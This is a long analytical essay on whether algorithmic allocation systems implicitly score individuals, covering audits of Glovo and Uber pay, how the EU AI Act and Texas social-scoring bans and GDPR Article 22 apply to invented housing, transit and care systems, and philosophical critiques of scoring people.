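If somebody programs a system to compute a concealed score and use it later, the system has to store the score somewhere. Investigators can intercept the score if the company's servers send it to the app. If it stays on the servers, they need an inspection, a leak or a legal right to the data.

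A represented valuation that emerges during training leaves no such trace. The software normally discards the activations after each choice, the database has no column for the value, and the app receives only the result. Foodinho's staff did not at first know what "rating" meant, but someone at Glovo had named it and written the code. With an emergent valuation, there may be no one at the company who knows about it, so an employee who says that the system does not score riders could be honestly mistaken.

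If investigators search a company's databases and traffic thoroughly and find no score, they have good evidence that the company isn't concealing one, but almost no evidence that one hasn't emerged inside the neural network. To check for an emergent score, they need decision logs or the network itself.

Foodinho's order assignment shows how logs could help. In 2022 the company told the Garante that the system used five inputs: the rider's vehicle, position and phone battery, the distance to the pick-up point, and the distance from there to the customer. None of these describes a rider's past performance. If the list were complete, the system would have no basis for preferring one of two riders who matched on all five, so a log in which one of them kept getting the orders would show that something else mattered. But in 2023 the company mentioned factors missing from that list, including how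 much cash the rider was carrying and any orders already assigned from the same shop. An auditor who relied on the first list might have mistaken the effect of carrying cash for evidence that the system rated the rider poorly.

Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l’algoritmo* that Milan prosecutors objected in August 2026 to Glovo's offer to raise riders' pay from €10 to €14 an hour. An algorithm they called inscrutable decides how much time counts as work, and they argued that it would leave out about three hours in every ten. Outsiders can detect such a gap by comparing hours worked with hours paid, but that comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm treats some riders differently from others.

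### An audit from Uber drivers' own records

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues used this right to study Uber's pay in the UK in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on drivers' behalf, and 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

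Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In London in February 2023, it introduced *dynamic pricing*, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
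| What Uber keeps per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The first two rows compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation. The last row compares longer periods before and after a gap of about a year when the files did not include the fares passengers paid. Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but it took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips and more than half the fare on some trips.

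These figures describe how Uber split money between itself and its drivers as a group. The volunteers are a small, self-selected sample of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

The study offers only hints about whether Uber values individual drivers differently. Among 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, but some divergence afterwards was inevitable because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay had risen. The groups did not differ clearly in experience or hours worked. The drivers whose pay rose had accepted somewhat more of the trips they were offered, which fits some drivers' suspicion that Uber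 sends fewer trips to people who refuse them. It also fits the simpler explanation that drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting.

Uber's chief executive has described the company's aim as "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour. This is a reason to look for valuations of individual drivers, but the drivers' records cannot confirm that they exist. Each driver's data cover that driver's own trips and do not show which other drivers were nearby when Uber assigned each trip. The sample included about one in 390 UK drivers, so the researchers could hardly ever compare the driver who received a trip with those who did not.

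The pay figures do not rule out an individual valuation of drivers either. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay with an R² of 0.89. Because trips vary so much in length, a model could score that well even if Uber paid some drivers 5% less than others for identical trips.

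### Place, time and availability

Drivers can earn very different amounts from a system that does not distinguish between them. Suppose work near a station pays £24 an hour and work in the suburbs pays £14, whoever does it. Sam spends 30 hours a week near the station and 10 in the suburbs, while Tess does the reverse. Sam averages £21.50 an hour and Tess £16.50, although they would earn the same in the same place.

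Pay differences that look like individual scoring may instead reflect when and where people worked. *FairFare* (2025), which collected 76,625 rides from 45 American drivers, notes that Uber does not publish when its pricing changed in each region and may use different pricing in different areas at once. Two drivers whose records cover different months or cities may therefore have worked under different rules. In the British data, drivers who joined after dynamic pricing began earned more per hour than existing drivers. This could be because Uber favoured them or because they worked at better times and places.

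Availability is harder to deal with because it can produce a convincing behavioural valuation. Suppose the system always sends the nearest driver, and Sam usually parks closer to the station exit than Tess. Sam gets 80% of the trips that either of them could have taken, so a Bradley–Terry model estimates his strength at four times hers. The fitted scores would also predict who got the trips that the auditor had held back, as long as both drivers kept parking in the same places. The auditor could discover the mistake only from trips for which Tess was closer.

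Comparing drivers only at the same place and time can hide a real difference in how the system values them. Glovo's excellence score worked by letting some riders book the busiest shifts. An auditor who compared only riders on the same shift could find that high and low scorers received equal numbers of orders, and conclude that the score made no difference. The auditor also has to examine how riders got onto that shift. Similarly, if a ride-hailing system steers favoured drivers towards the station, adjusting for location removes the effect the auditor is looking for.

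An auditor looking for a personal valuation needs to know which drivers were available for each trip, where they were, what the system offered them and how it had influenced where they waited. Binns and colleagues point to a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. That helps a driver decide whether to take the trip, but an auditor would also need a record of the drivers the system passed over.

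## What laws against social scoring cover

The European Union and Texas both ban social scoring by AI systems, but each ban covers only certain evaluations that lead to certain kinds of treatment. Proving that a system assigns values to individual people therefore doesn't by itself prove that anyone has broken the law. Other laws restrict automated decisions whether or not they rely on a score.

### The elements of the EU ban

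The EU's AI Act is a general law on AI systems, and Article 5(1)(c) contains its ban on social scoring. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers supplying an AI system as well as using one, so it can apply both to a company that sells housing software and to the city that runs it. A system falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people.
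- It does so over "a certain period of time".
- It relies on their social behaviour, or on known, inferred or predicted characteristics of the person.
- It produces a social score that leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
- The treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give an authoritative interpretation.

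Most allocation systems easily meet the conditions on evaluation and data. Evaluating a person involves some judgement about them, while classifying people can mean just sorting them by age or height. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering, obeying traffic rules and the way someone uses a service. Personal characteristics include income, address, health and household members. Almost any application for housing or care asks about several of these.

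The time condition is less clear. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes it to mean that the data should cover a period of time, and that a single rating based on one very specific context is not enough. Its example is a refugee camp where an authority analyses data from cameras and motion sensors to judge who might try to abscond. The VI-SPDAT, the Los Angeles questionnaire, takes a few minutes to fill in but asks about events over six months, so an AI system that used similar answers might or might not meet the condition. The Commission also warns against reading the condition in a way that makes the ban easy to evade.

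### What counts as a score

The European Commission lists numbers, rankings and labels as examples of scores, but the list is not exhaustive. A stored risk score or Whittle index would qualify. The guidelines on social scoring do not mention values that exist only in a network's activations, so it remains open whether such a value can be a "social score".

The treatment must also result from the score. On that reading, a behavioural valuation is not enough, because an auditor fits its numbers after the choices are made, so they cannot have caused those choices. An implied valuation that nothing computes is not enough either. A represented valuation can cause treatment, and if altering it in the network changes who gets a flat, that is direct evidence that it does.

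A solver that outputs only a list of names does, in a sense, label people as "housed" or "not housed". But these labels are the treatment itself, so it is hard to see how they could also cause it.

The ban can apply even when the score is not the only cause of the harm. If officials combine the score with their own judgement, for example, the AI output must still play "a sufficiently important role". The ban can also apply when a different organization produced the score, or when the harm has not happened yet but the system is capable of causing it.

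Unfavourable treatment means faring worse than other people, even if no particular damage results. The European Commission adds that favouring some people, for example with priority for housing or resettlement, can count as treating the rest unfavourably. If flats are scarce, anyone who is denied a flat because of their score is therefore treated unfavourably.

### Unrelated data and disproportionate treatment

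Many systems meet the other conditions, so the outcome often depends on where the data came from and how severe the consequences are. One of the European Commission's examples is a labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who gets state support. Age and education are relevant, but marital status, chronic illness and addiction have no apparent connection to the purpose. Another is a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from behaviour on social platforms or the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

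As an example of disproportionate treatment, the guidelines describe a municipality that rates residents' trustworthiness. It withdraws benefits from people whose ratings are low partly because they returned library books late or volunteered too little.

The ban does not cover lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, if the data are relevant and any unfavorable treatment is justified and proportionate. This can include credit scores based on income and debts, higher insurance premiums for drivers whose cars record speeding, and an online shop's faster refunds for customers who rarely return goods, since other customers still get the standard process. The European Commission also accepts that an authority may use data on how people behaved in a refugee camp to decide on their resettlement, if it follows migration law.

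These permitted systems all score people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines focus on how a system is used and what the score leads to, not on whether a scoring mechanism exists. An investigator who finds a score therefore still has to learn which data went into it and what happened to the people with low scores.

Under the guidelines, the supplier and the user of a system must show during an official inspection that the practice is legitimate, including what data the system uses and why the treatment is proportionate. This would help an inspector who suspected a city of using unrelated data, but it does not clearly require the city to prove that its network contains no valuation of people.

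### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate EU law on the use of personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a score can itself be such a decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and passes it to lenders. The CJEU held that calculating this probability is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low value led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court saw a risk that companies could get around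 Article 22 by dividing the work between them if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision.

The same reasoning might apply to a housing agency whose staff approve the top names on a computer's list. An auditor with decision logs could measure how strongly the staff rely on the list by checking how often they depart from its order. If many people got housing without a score, as some did in Los Angeles, that would weaken the claim that the score determines who gets housing. The judgment also concerned a score passed to another organization for use in a contract, so applying it to a score that an agency produces for its own staff would extend the judgment.

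SCHUFA placed each person in a group with comparable characteristics and used the group's past behaviour to predict that person's. The CJEU classed this as profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the European Commission considers that it may also be an evaluation under Article 5(1)(c), the ban on social scoring. ARMMAN's index for phone calls to mothers similarly drew most of its information from other women. A value can therefore count as an evaluation of a person even if it mainly reflects how other people behaved.

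According to FPF, the CJEU held in a later case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that companies must give people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, including the procedures and principles behind a score.

### The Texas law

Section 552.053 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of its wording resembles the EU ban. The original bill, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, was even closer to the European text, but legislators made important changes to it.

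| | EU ban | Texas bill as introduced | Texas law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Public and private bodies | Government bodies | Government bodies, except hospital districts and higher education |
| Period of time | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| What the system produces | A social score | A social score | A "social score or similar categorical estimation or valuation" |
| Intent to score | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Required |
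| Harm | Treatment in an unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Both of these and the infringement of a legal right | Any one of the three |

The word "valuation" seems to bring the Texas law closer to covering the per-person values that optimizers can imply or networks can represent. But "categorical" may modify "valuation" as well as "estimation". If so, the law might cover only values that sort people into categories, such as "high priority". The chapter does not define any of these terms.

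The intent requirement is the larger obstacle. A government body must use the system "with the intent to calculate or assign" the score or valuation, and the intent is presumably that of the officials, not the software. Suppose a city trains a network to keep as many people housed as possible, and the network develops a value for each applicant. The city intended to house people and may not have known that the values existed, so the law may not cover the network. Legislators added the intent requirement after the bill was introduced.

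The final law is broader in other respects. The original bill would have covered only systems that caused all three kinds of harm at once. It also excluded any AI system developed for commercial purposes, which could have exempted software that a city bought from a company.

The law's separate section on discrimination provides that unequal effects on different groups are not enough by themselves to prove an intent to discriminate. That rule doesn't extend to social scoring, for which the Texas Legislature did not specify what evidence would establish intent. A contract that calls for a "client value score" would be strong evidence of what officials intended, while a pattern in a network's activations would be weak evidence.

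Only the state's attorney general can sue under the chapter, though a person who suspects that a system has scored them can complain. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the violator fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. The penalty for a continuing violation can reach $40,000 a day.

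After a complaint, the attorney general may demand high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, data and outputs. These would probably reveal a score that the developers designed, but not one that emerged in training. The attorney general may also request other documentation that is "reasonably necessary", although it is unclear whether that includes a copy of the network.

The law gives agencies a reason to test their own systems for violations, because a defendant who discovers a violation through testing is not liable for it. But it omits the original bill's right to appeal harmful AI decisions and receive an explanation. It also overrides local rules on the use of AI, so a Texas city cannot pass a broader ban on scoring.

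### Three invented systems

Three invented cases show how these conditions work together. Assume that each system counts as AI and that a local public body runs it.

The *housing matcher* uses a form that asks about income, health, household size and time spent homeless. It uses the answers to estimate how much a flat would raise each applicant's chance of being housed in two years. It stores these estimated gains and offers the flats to the applicants with the largest gains.

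The *transit dispatcher* is a neural network that assigns passengers to bookable minibuses. The transport authority trained it to complete as many trips as possible and did not train it to rate anyone. Auditors find that the network encodes how likely each passenger is to miss a booking, based on past bookings. When they lower that value for a passenger without changing anything else, the network offers that passenger an earlier bus.

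The *care-hours allocator* divides a fixed number of home-care hours among older and disabled people. It uses each person's application form and a year of their social media posts to calculate a need score from 0 to 1, then assigns hours based on that score. The network has learned to give lower scores to people who post often about friends and outings.

| Condition | Housing matcher | Transit dispatcher | Care-hours allocator |
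|---|---|---|---|
| Public body (Texas only) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a hospital district runs it |
| Evaluates or classifies people | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Period of time (EU only) | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Uses behaviour or characteristics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score or valuation | Yes | Unsettled | Yes |
| Intent to assign it (Texas only) | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Leads to unfavourable treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
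| Unrelated context | No | No | Probably |
| Unjustified or disproportionate | Probably not | Depends on the consequences | Probably |
| Infringes another legal right (Texas only) | Not on these facts | Not on these facts | Possibly |
| Likely result under the EU ban | Allowed | Uncertain | Banned |
| Likely result under the Texas ban | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The housing matcher meets most of the conditions, including a stored number that can keep someone from getting a flat. It is probably still lawful because people supplied the data for a housing decision, and a city with too few flats has to turn some applicants away. Marking people down for late library books would use data unrelated to housing, and removing them from the list for one missed appointment might be disproportionate.

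In Texas, infringing another legal right could also matter. Tang and colleagues' optimizer for Los Angeles can adjust the price of housing by racial group to meet fairness constraints. A Texas city that copied this feature would be open to a claim that it had violated the constitutional right to equal protection. If a court agreed, the city could have breached the scoring ban even though all its data came from housing applications.

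The transit dispatcher is harder to classify. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that are intended or used to evaluate people and that assign them scores. The transit authority could argue that it only wanted to fill buses and never saw a score. Passengers could respond that the ban does not require the score to be displayed, and that the auditors' intervention shows the causal link the guidelines require.

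Even if the passengers won that argument, the ban would apply only if the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate, because the data came from the same service. Making someone who often misses bookings wait ten minutes longer resembles the shop reserving faster refunds for reliable customers. Denying transport to a dialysis patient who missed bookings while in hospital would be very different.

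In Texas, the passengers could only complain to the attorney general, who would also have to prove intent. The audit might help show intent if the authority kept using the network after reading the findings, but knowing that a system calculates a value is not necessarily the same as intending it to. The exemption from liability might protect the authority if it had found the value through its own testing.

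The care-hours allocator is the clearest violation. The county designed the need score, so intent is easy to show, and the European Commission already treats social media behaviour as unrelated in its example about welfare fraud. A few photographs of a day out are weak grounds for reducing someone's help with washing and dressing, and people did not post them for a care assessment, though the county could argue that they are relevant because they show how well people manage.

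Suppose the county retrains the network to go straight from the posts to an output such as "six hours a week", with no need score. The same people could lose the same hours for the same reason. But because the output would now be the hours of care, an investigator would need to find an earlier value inside the network that led to it. The case under the Texas ban would also weaken, because the county could say it intended only to assign hours. If a private company ran the allocator for its own customers, the EU ban could still apply, but the Texas ban would not.

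### Rules that need no score

GDPR Article 22 could apply to that allocator without anyone searching for a score. It depends on whether the system made the decision without a person and whether the decision significantly affected someone. Losing several hours of care a week would almost certainly count as a significant effect, whereas waiting ten more minutes for a minibus probably would not. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

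In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted, it deactivated the accounts permanently, and the drivers lost their income from Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

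The case started in France, where a human rights association filed the original complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and it examined events from 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber has since stopped the practices but appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

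Customer ratings played a large part in the Uber case, but they might not count as social scoring. The European Commission excludes ratings that simply add up users' opinions of a service, such as a driver's ratings on an online platform, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the person. The events also predate the AI Act. Under Article 22, the authority had to establish that Uber's software cut people off from work without human review. It did not have to decide whether a rating was a social score or how the software valued a driver.

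Article 22 would not have prevented Uber from using the same ratings if its employees had properly reviewed each case. The article also does not require an investigator to find out whether a network assigns value to drivers in some other way, for instance when allocating the best trips.

Other rules apply whether or not a system produces a score. Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, an organization that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. FPF closely links this principle to the ban on scoring people with data from unrelated contexts. The care-hours allocator could therefore be unlawful because of how the county obtained and used the posts, whatever the network calculates from them. FPF also describes a Dutch tax authority database that recorded signals of possible fraud from many sources. The Dutch data protection authority found the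 database unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose.

Discrimination law applies if an allocation disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Auditors can often test for this by comparing outcomes between groups, as Karvonen and Marks did with job applications, without having to show that the system holds a value for each person.

### Enforcement and delayed duties

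The social scoring ban has so far led to much less enforcement than the rules on personal data. In an analysis published before the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, FPF reported that no authority had announced any action under the ban. The ban had applied since February 2025 and its enforcement provisions since August 2025. Neither the guidelines nor any decided case has settled whether a value inside a neural network is a social score.

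The AI Act also regulates systems that it classes as high-risk but does not ban. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists tools for managing workers and some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. Many systems that allocate care, benefits or delivery shifts are therefore likely to be high-risk. Their suppliers and users will have duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, whether or not the system scores anyone.

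These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including those used for access to public services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in setting up national oversight and writing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

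The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk requirements does not affect the social scoring ban or the GDPR. But a city that introduces a housing optimizer in 2026 does not yet have to meet the requirements for data quality and human oversight, which could have given auditors more information.

The same regulation may make it easier to audit AI systems for bias. The AI Act originally let suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has extended that permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. A city could therefore use data on ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to check whether its housing matcher systematically underestimates how much some groups would gain from a flat.

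## Whether a ban on scoring can be meaningful for optimizers

When the county retrained its care-hours allocator to go straight from posts to hours, the need score disappeared, but the same people could still lose the same hours. A sceptic could build a general argument on that case:

1. Any system that optimizes the allocation of a scarce resource ranks people, at least implicitly.
2. A ban that covers implicit rankings therefore forbids optimized allocation itself.
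3. A ban that covers only written scores changes nothing, because an operator can delete the score and treat everyone as before.
4. So a ban on scoring is either too broad or idle.

### Whether every optimizer ranks people

An optimizer ranks people in the simplest problems, where the threshold rule applies. It may not rank them when applicants affect one another, as C and D did. Concern for fairness between groups can also rule out a single ranking, even if nobody's benefit depends on anyone else's.

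Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, study systems that put people or items in order. The objective is

α × usefulness − (1 − α) × unfairness.

Higher places in the list have higher values, and usefulness is the sum of each person's relevance multiplied by the value of their place. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' averages of that product. Singh and colleagues prove that, for any α below 1 and the usual kinds of place values, in some cases no score based on relevance and group produces the best order for every pool.

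The proof uses people who differ only in their group. In an invented example, four equally needy applicants get housing appointments one after another, and the four places in the order are worth 10, 5, 4 and 3. One applicant is from the north of the city and three are from the south.

| Northerner's place | Value to the northerner | Average value to the southerners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 4 | 6 |
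| 2nd | 5 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4th | 3 | 6.33 | 3.33 |

In a pool of three southerners and one northerner, the southerners all have the same score, so the northerner must come first or last, and last is fairer. In a pool of three northerners and one southerner, it is fairer for the southerner to come last. A fixed score cannot put the south ahead in the first pool and the north ahead in the second. The best order in either pool puts the only applicant from their region second, and a fixed score cannot produce that order either.

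Singh and colleagues prove that adding randomness to the scores does not solve the problem. In a simulation with lists of eight, orders based on the best possible scores fell well short of the best possible orders. A method that built each list place by place, keeping the four most promising partial lists at each step, came much closer. But that method still starts from a numerical estimate of each person's relevance, even though its orders do not follow one ranking.

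An optimizer that maximizes the geometric mean of expected benefits is another exception, because it gives everyone an equal chance in a lottery and so ranks nobody. The sceptic's claim therefore holds for many practical systems but not for every optimizer. A ban on every implied ranking would cover those practical systems.

### Whether covering implied rankings would forbid optimization

A ban can cover implied rankings without forbidding all of them. The EU ban allows explicit scores, such as the housing matcher's, that use relevant data and lead to proportionate treatment. Legislators could extend the ban to implied valuations and keep those two limits. It would then cover an optimizer that used library fines to decide who gets a flat, but not one that used housing history, whether or not either system computed a score.

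The sceptic could reply that the limits, rather than the word "scoring", now determine which systems are lawful. This is a fair criticism of the ban's name, but the rule would still prohibit some systems and allow others.

A ban on unrelated data would also make some optimizers less accurate, because unrelated data can be predictive. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, mentions a reported correlation between creditworthiness and buying premium birdseed. A network trained only for accuracy will use such a correlation if it finds one. The ban would therefore restrict optimization but fall far short of prohibiting it.

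### Whether deleting the score defeats the ban

Deleting a score may prevent other harm even if the system treats people the same way. An agency can sell a stored score, combine it with other records or pass it to people who don't know how it was calculated, none of which it can do with an activation the software discards after each decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR and discrimination law can apply without a score, but they leave gaps. Article 22 would not forbid the cuts in care if an official had properly reviewed them, and discrimination law does not treat people who post about days out as a protected group. Legislators could close such gaps by forbidding systems from reducing anyone's care because of unrelated behaviour, however the system arrives at the decision, with or without a score.

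The argument therefore fails against a ban on treating people in certain ways for certain reasons. The reasons the ban should cover depend on what is wrong with being scored.

### One number across unrelated spheres

The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers one answer in *Spheres of Justice*. According to Ronald Dworkin's 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, the book argues mainly that each kind of good has its own principle of distribution, and that success in one sphere must not allow someone to dominate another. Medicine, for example, should be distributed by need and higher education by talent, and a rich person should not be able to buy votes. On this view, it is acceptable for someone to come last for a flat because others need it more, but much worse if one reliability rating puts the same person last for flats, buses and home care.

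In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) builds on Walzer's spheres to argue that privacy requires information to move only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. Her 2019 article describes each movement by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the conditions attached. When a transport authority sends a passenger's missed bookings to the housing office, the subject and the information stay the same, but the recipient changes. The transfer can therefore violate the passenger's privacy even if the authority held the data lawfully.

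Dworkin objected that people do not agree on where the spheres begin and end. The United States pays for some medical care for poor people, but much less than the middle classes buy for themselves, so it is unclear whether medicine there is a matter of need or of money. Walzer answered in The New York Review of Books that there are no preordained spheres. He said people have to discover them by studying and interpreting their own society, and that the boundaries can move.

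Walzer's answer means that someone has to rule on disputed cases, such as whether photographs of a day out are relevant to home care. Dworkin's objection is a serious problem for a complete theory of justice, but a smaller one for a ban. Few people would defend using library fines to allocate housing, and a ban could do some good even if it covered only such clear cases.

The same issue came up in a debate about China's social credit system in *A Dystopian Future?*, edited by Orgad and Reijers (2019). Wessel Reijers argues that such a system differs from a taxi passenger's rating because it judges someone as a citizen and links unrelated activities, such as jaywalking and access to train tickets. He adds that it encourages people to do good for the score and to conform to a list of approved behaviour. Jens van 't Klooster replies that markets also shape behaviour and often fail to reward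 virtue, yet philosophers don't usually condemn them for it. He blames the surrounding institutions for the serious faults, including surveillance, opaque rules and the lack of any way to appeal.

If van 't Klooster is right, the remedy is better institutions rather than a ban. But the comparison with markets does not answer the complaint about linking unrelated activities. Walzer makes the same complaint about money, so he wants to stop people from buying political power.

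### A common scale and nothing to contest

Scoring may also be wrong because it puts people on a common scale. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric and analyse it as a form of power. *What Numbers Do* adds that numbers turn differences of kind into differences of degree. For example, a patient who needs a ground-floor flat near a dialysis clinic and a family escaping violence have different needs, but an objective that counts people still housed after two years treats those needs as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing.

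Individual scores may also weaken the categories that people use to claim rights together. According to a Jotwell review of *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy worry that such scoring erodes the categories of inclusion and exclusion for which the legal system was made. For example, single parents can campaign against a rule that excludes them, but they would find it harder to organize if each had a different score and nobody could tell what they had in common.

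When two people need the same flat, it is difficult to choose between them without a common scale. A queue ranks them by waiting time, and a priority rule ranks them by some other fact. A rule that uses one fact at a time, such as veterans first and then age, at least avoids combining all the facts into one overall value. Only an equal lottery avoids comparing the applicants altogether, and the city must still decide who can enter it.

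Another complaint is that people who are scored have nothing to contest. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale describe automated scoring as opaque and lacking oversight. They note that American credit law focuses on a person's credit history rather than on how companies derive scores from it. Someone who knows why a decision was made can correct a mistake, argue that a rule is unfair or change what they do. *No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. A city could still choose to explain its decisions, because allowing appeals has benefits whether or not people have that right.

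This complaint is a reason not to delete scores. A person who learns that their need score is 0.3 because of their social media posts can dispute both the number and the use of the posts, while someone told only "six hours a week" has much less to dispute. Nissenbaum (2019) points out that machine learning can sort people for different treatment without relying on any meaningful concept, so there may not even be a category to object to.

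The three kinds of valuation differ in which of these wrongs they can involve.

| Wrong | Implied valuation | Behavioural valuation | Represented valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value across unrelated spheres | Yes, if one objective covers several services or the estimates use unrelated data | Not by itself, though it can reveal the pattern | Yes, if the network uses the value in several services or bases it on unrelated data |
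| A common scale | Yes, through the choice of objective | Only if someone treats the fitted numbers as measures of people | Yes, if the network combines different needs into one value |
| Nothing to contest | Yes, if the objective or the estimates are secret | No, it can give people evidence for an appeal | Yes, especially if even the operator does not know about it |

A behavioural valuation can harm people only if someone keeps the numbers and acts on them. An implied valuation may not exist as a number anywhere, but the designers chose the objective and can answer for it. A represented valuation can affect decisions as directly as an explicit score, and it is the hardest to contest.

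### Limits on inputs

Legislators who want to prevent these wrongs could regulate the data instead of the score. A city might let its housing optimizer use only income, household size, disability and housing history. Inspectors could check this without looking inside the network. However, the optimizer would lose some information that would have helped people in need. For instance, hospital records might show that an applicant is much sicker than the form suggests.

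Inference can defeat such limits. Nissenbaum (2019) describes a food chain in which companies produce sensitive "higher-order" data from more ordinary data. The retailer Target used purchase records to identify pregnant customers, and researchers have inferred people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. A network could similarly infer an applicant's religion from a permitted address and a permitted list of household names. A rule that lists forbidden topics would miss raw data such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning until someone analyses them.

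### Required invariance

A stricter rule would require that the allocation stay the same when an applicant's unrelated behaviour changes. An auditor could submit the same pool twice, changing only one person's library fines, and check that nobody's result changes. Engineers might meet this requirement by erasing the unrelated information from the network's activations.

Suppose that many applicants look identical on housing data, but a flat would raise the chance of being housed in two years by 50 percentage points for the half who rarely miss a bus booking and by 40 points for the other half. If the city may use booking records, it can give every flat to someone who gains 50 points. Without the records it cannot tell the two groups apart, so the average gain falls to 45 points and the city houses, on average, one person fewer for every 20 flats.

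It is also unclear what else the auditor should change. Suppose missed bookings led to a suspension from the bus service, and the applicant then lost a job. If the auditor changes only the bookings, the system passes even though it still penalizes the applicant for their consequences. If the auditor also restores the job, the system may fail for using employment status, which is relevant to housing. A law would have to specify which consequences the auditor should change, which requires a view about causes as well as about where one sphere ends.

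### Published welfare weights

A city could instead publish how much each person's benefit counts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems whose choices affect many people with conflicting preferences. Its basic objective multiplies each person's welfare by a weight and adds up the results. A system can have such weights even if nobody publishes them. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, training a language model on pooled human judgements has the same average effect on welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. People who supply more of the judgements therefore have more influence, although nobody chose a weight for them.

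Publishing the weights makes them easier to contest, but it requires officials to state openly that some people's benefits count for less. Applicants may also exaggerate their benefits if the system relies on what they report. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider removing the incentive to misreport by picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. They prove that in the worst case this achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total benefit.

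The more basic problem is that the published weights may not be the ones that determine the allocation. If the optimizer also has constraints, their multipliers can change each person's effective weight.

### Bounds on individual harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how this happens when a designer guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare. The best solution then also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, in which person n's weight is

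wₙ + ηₙ.

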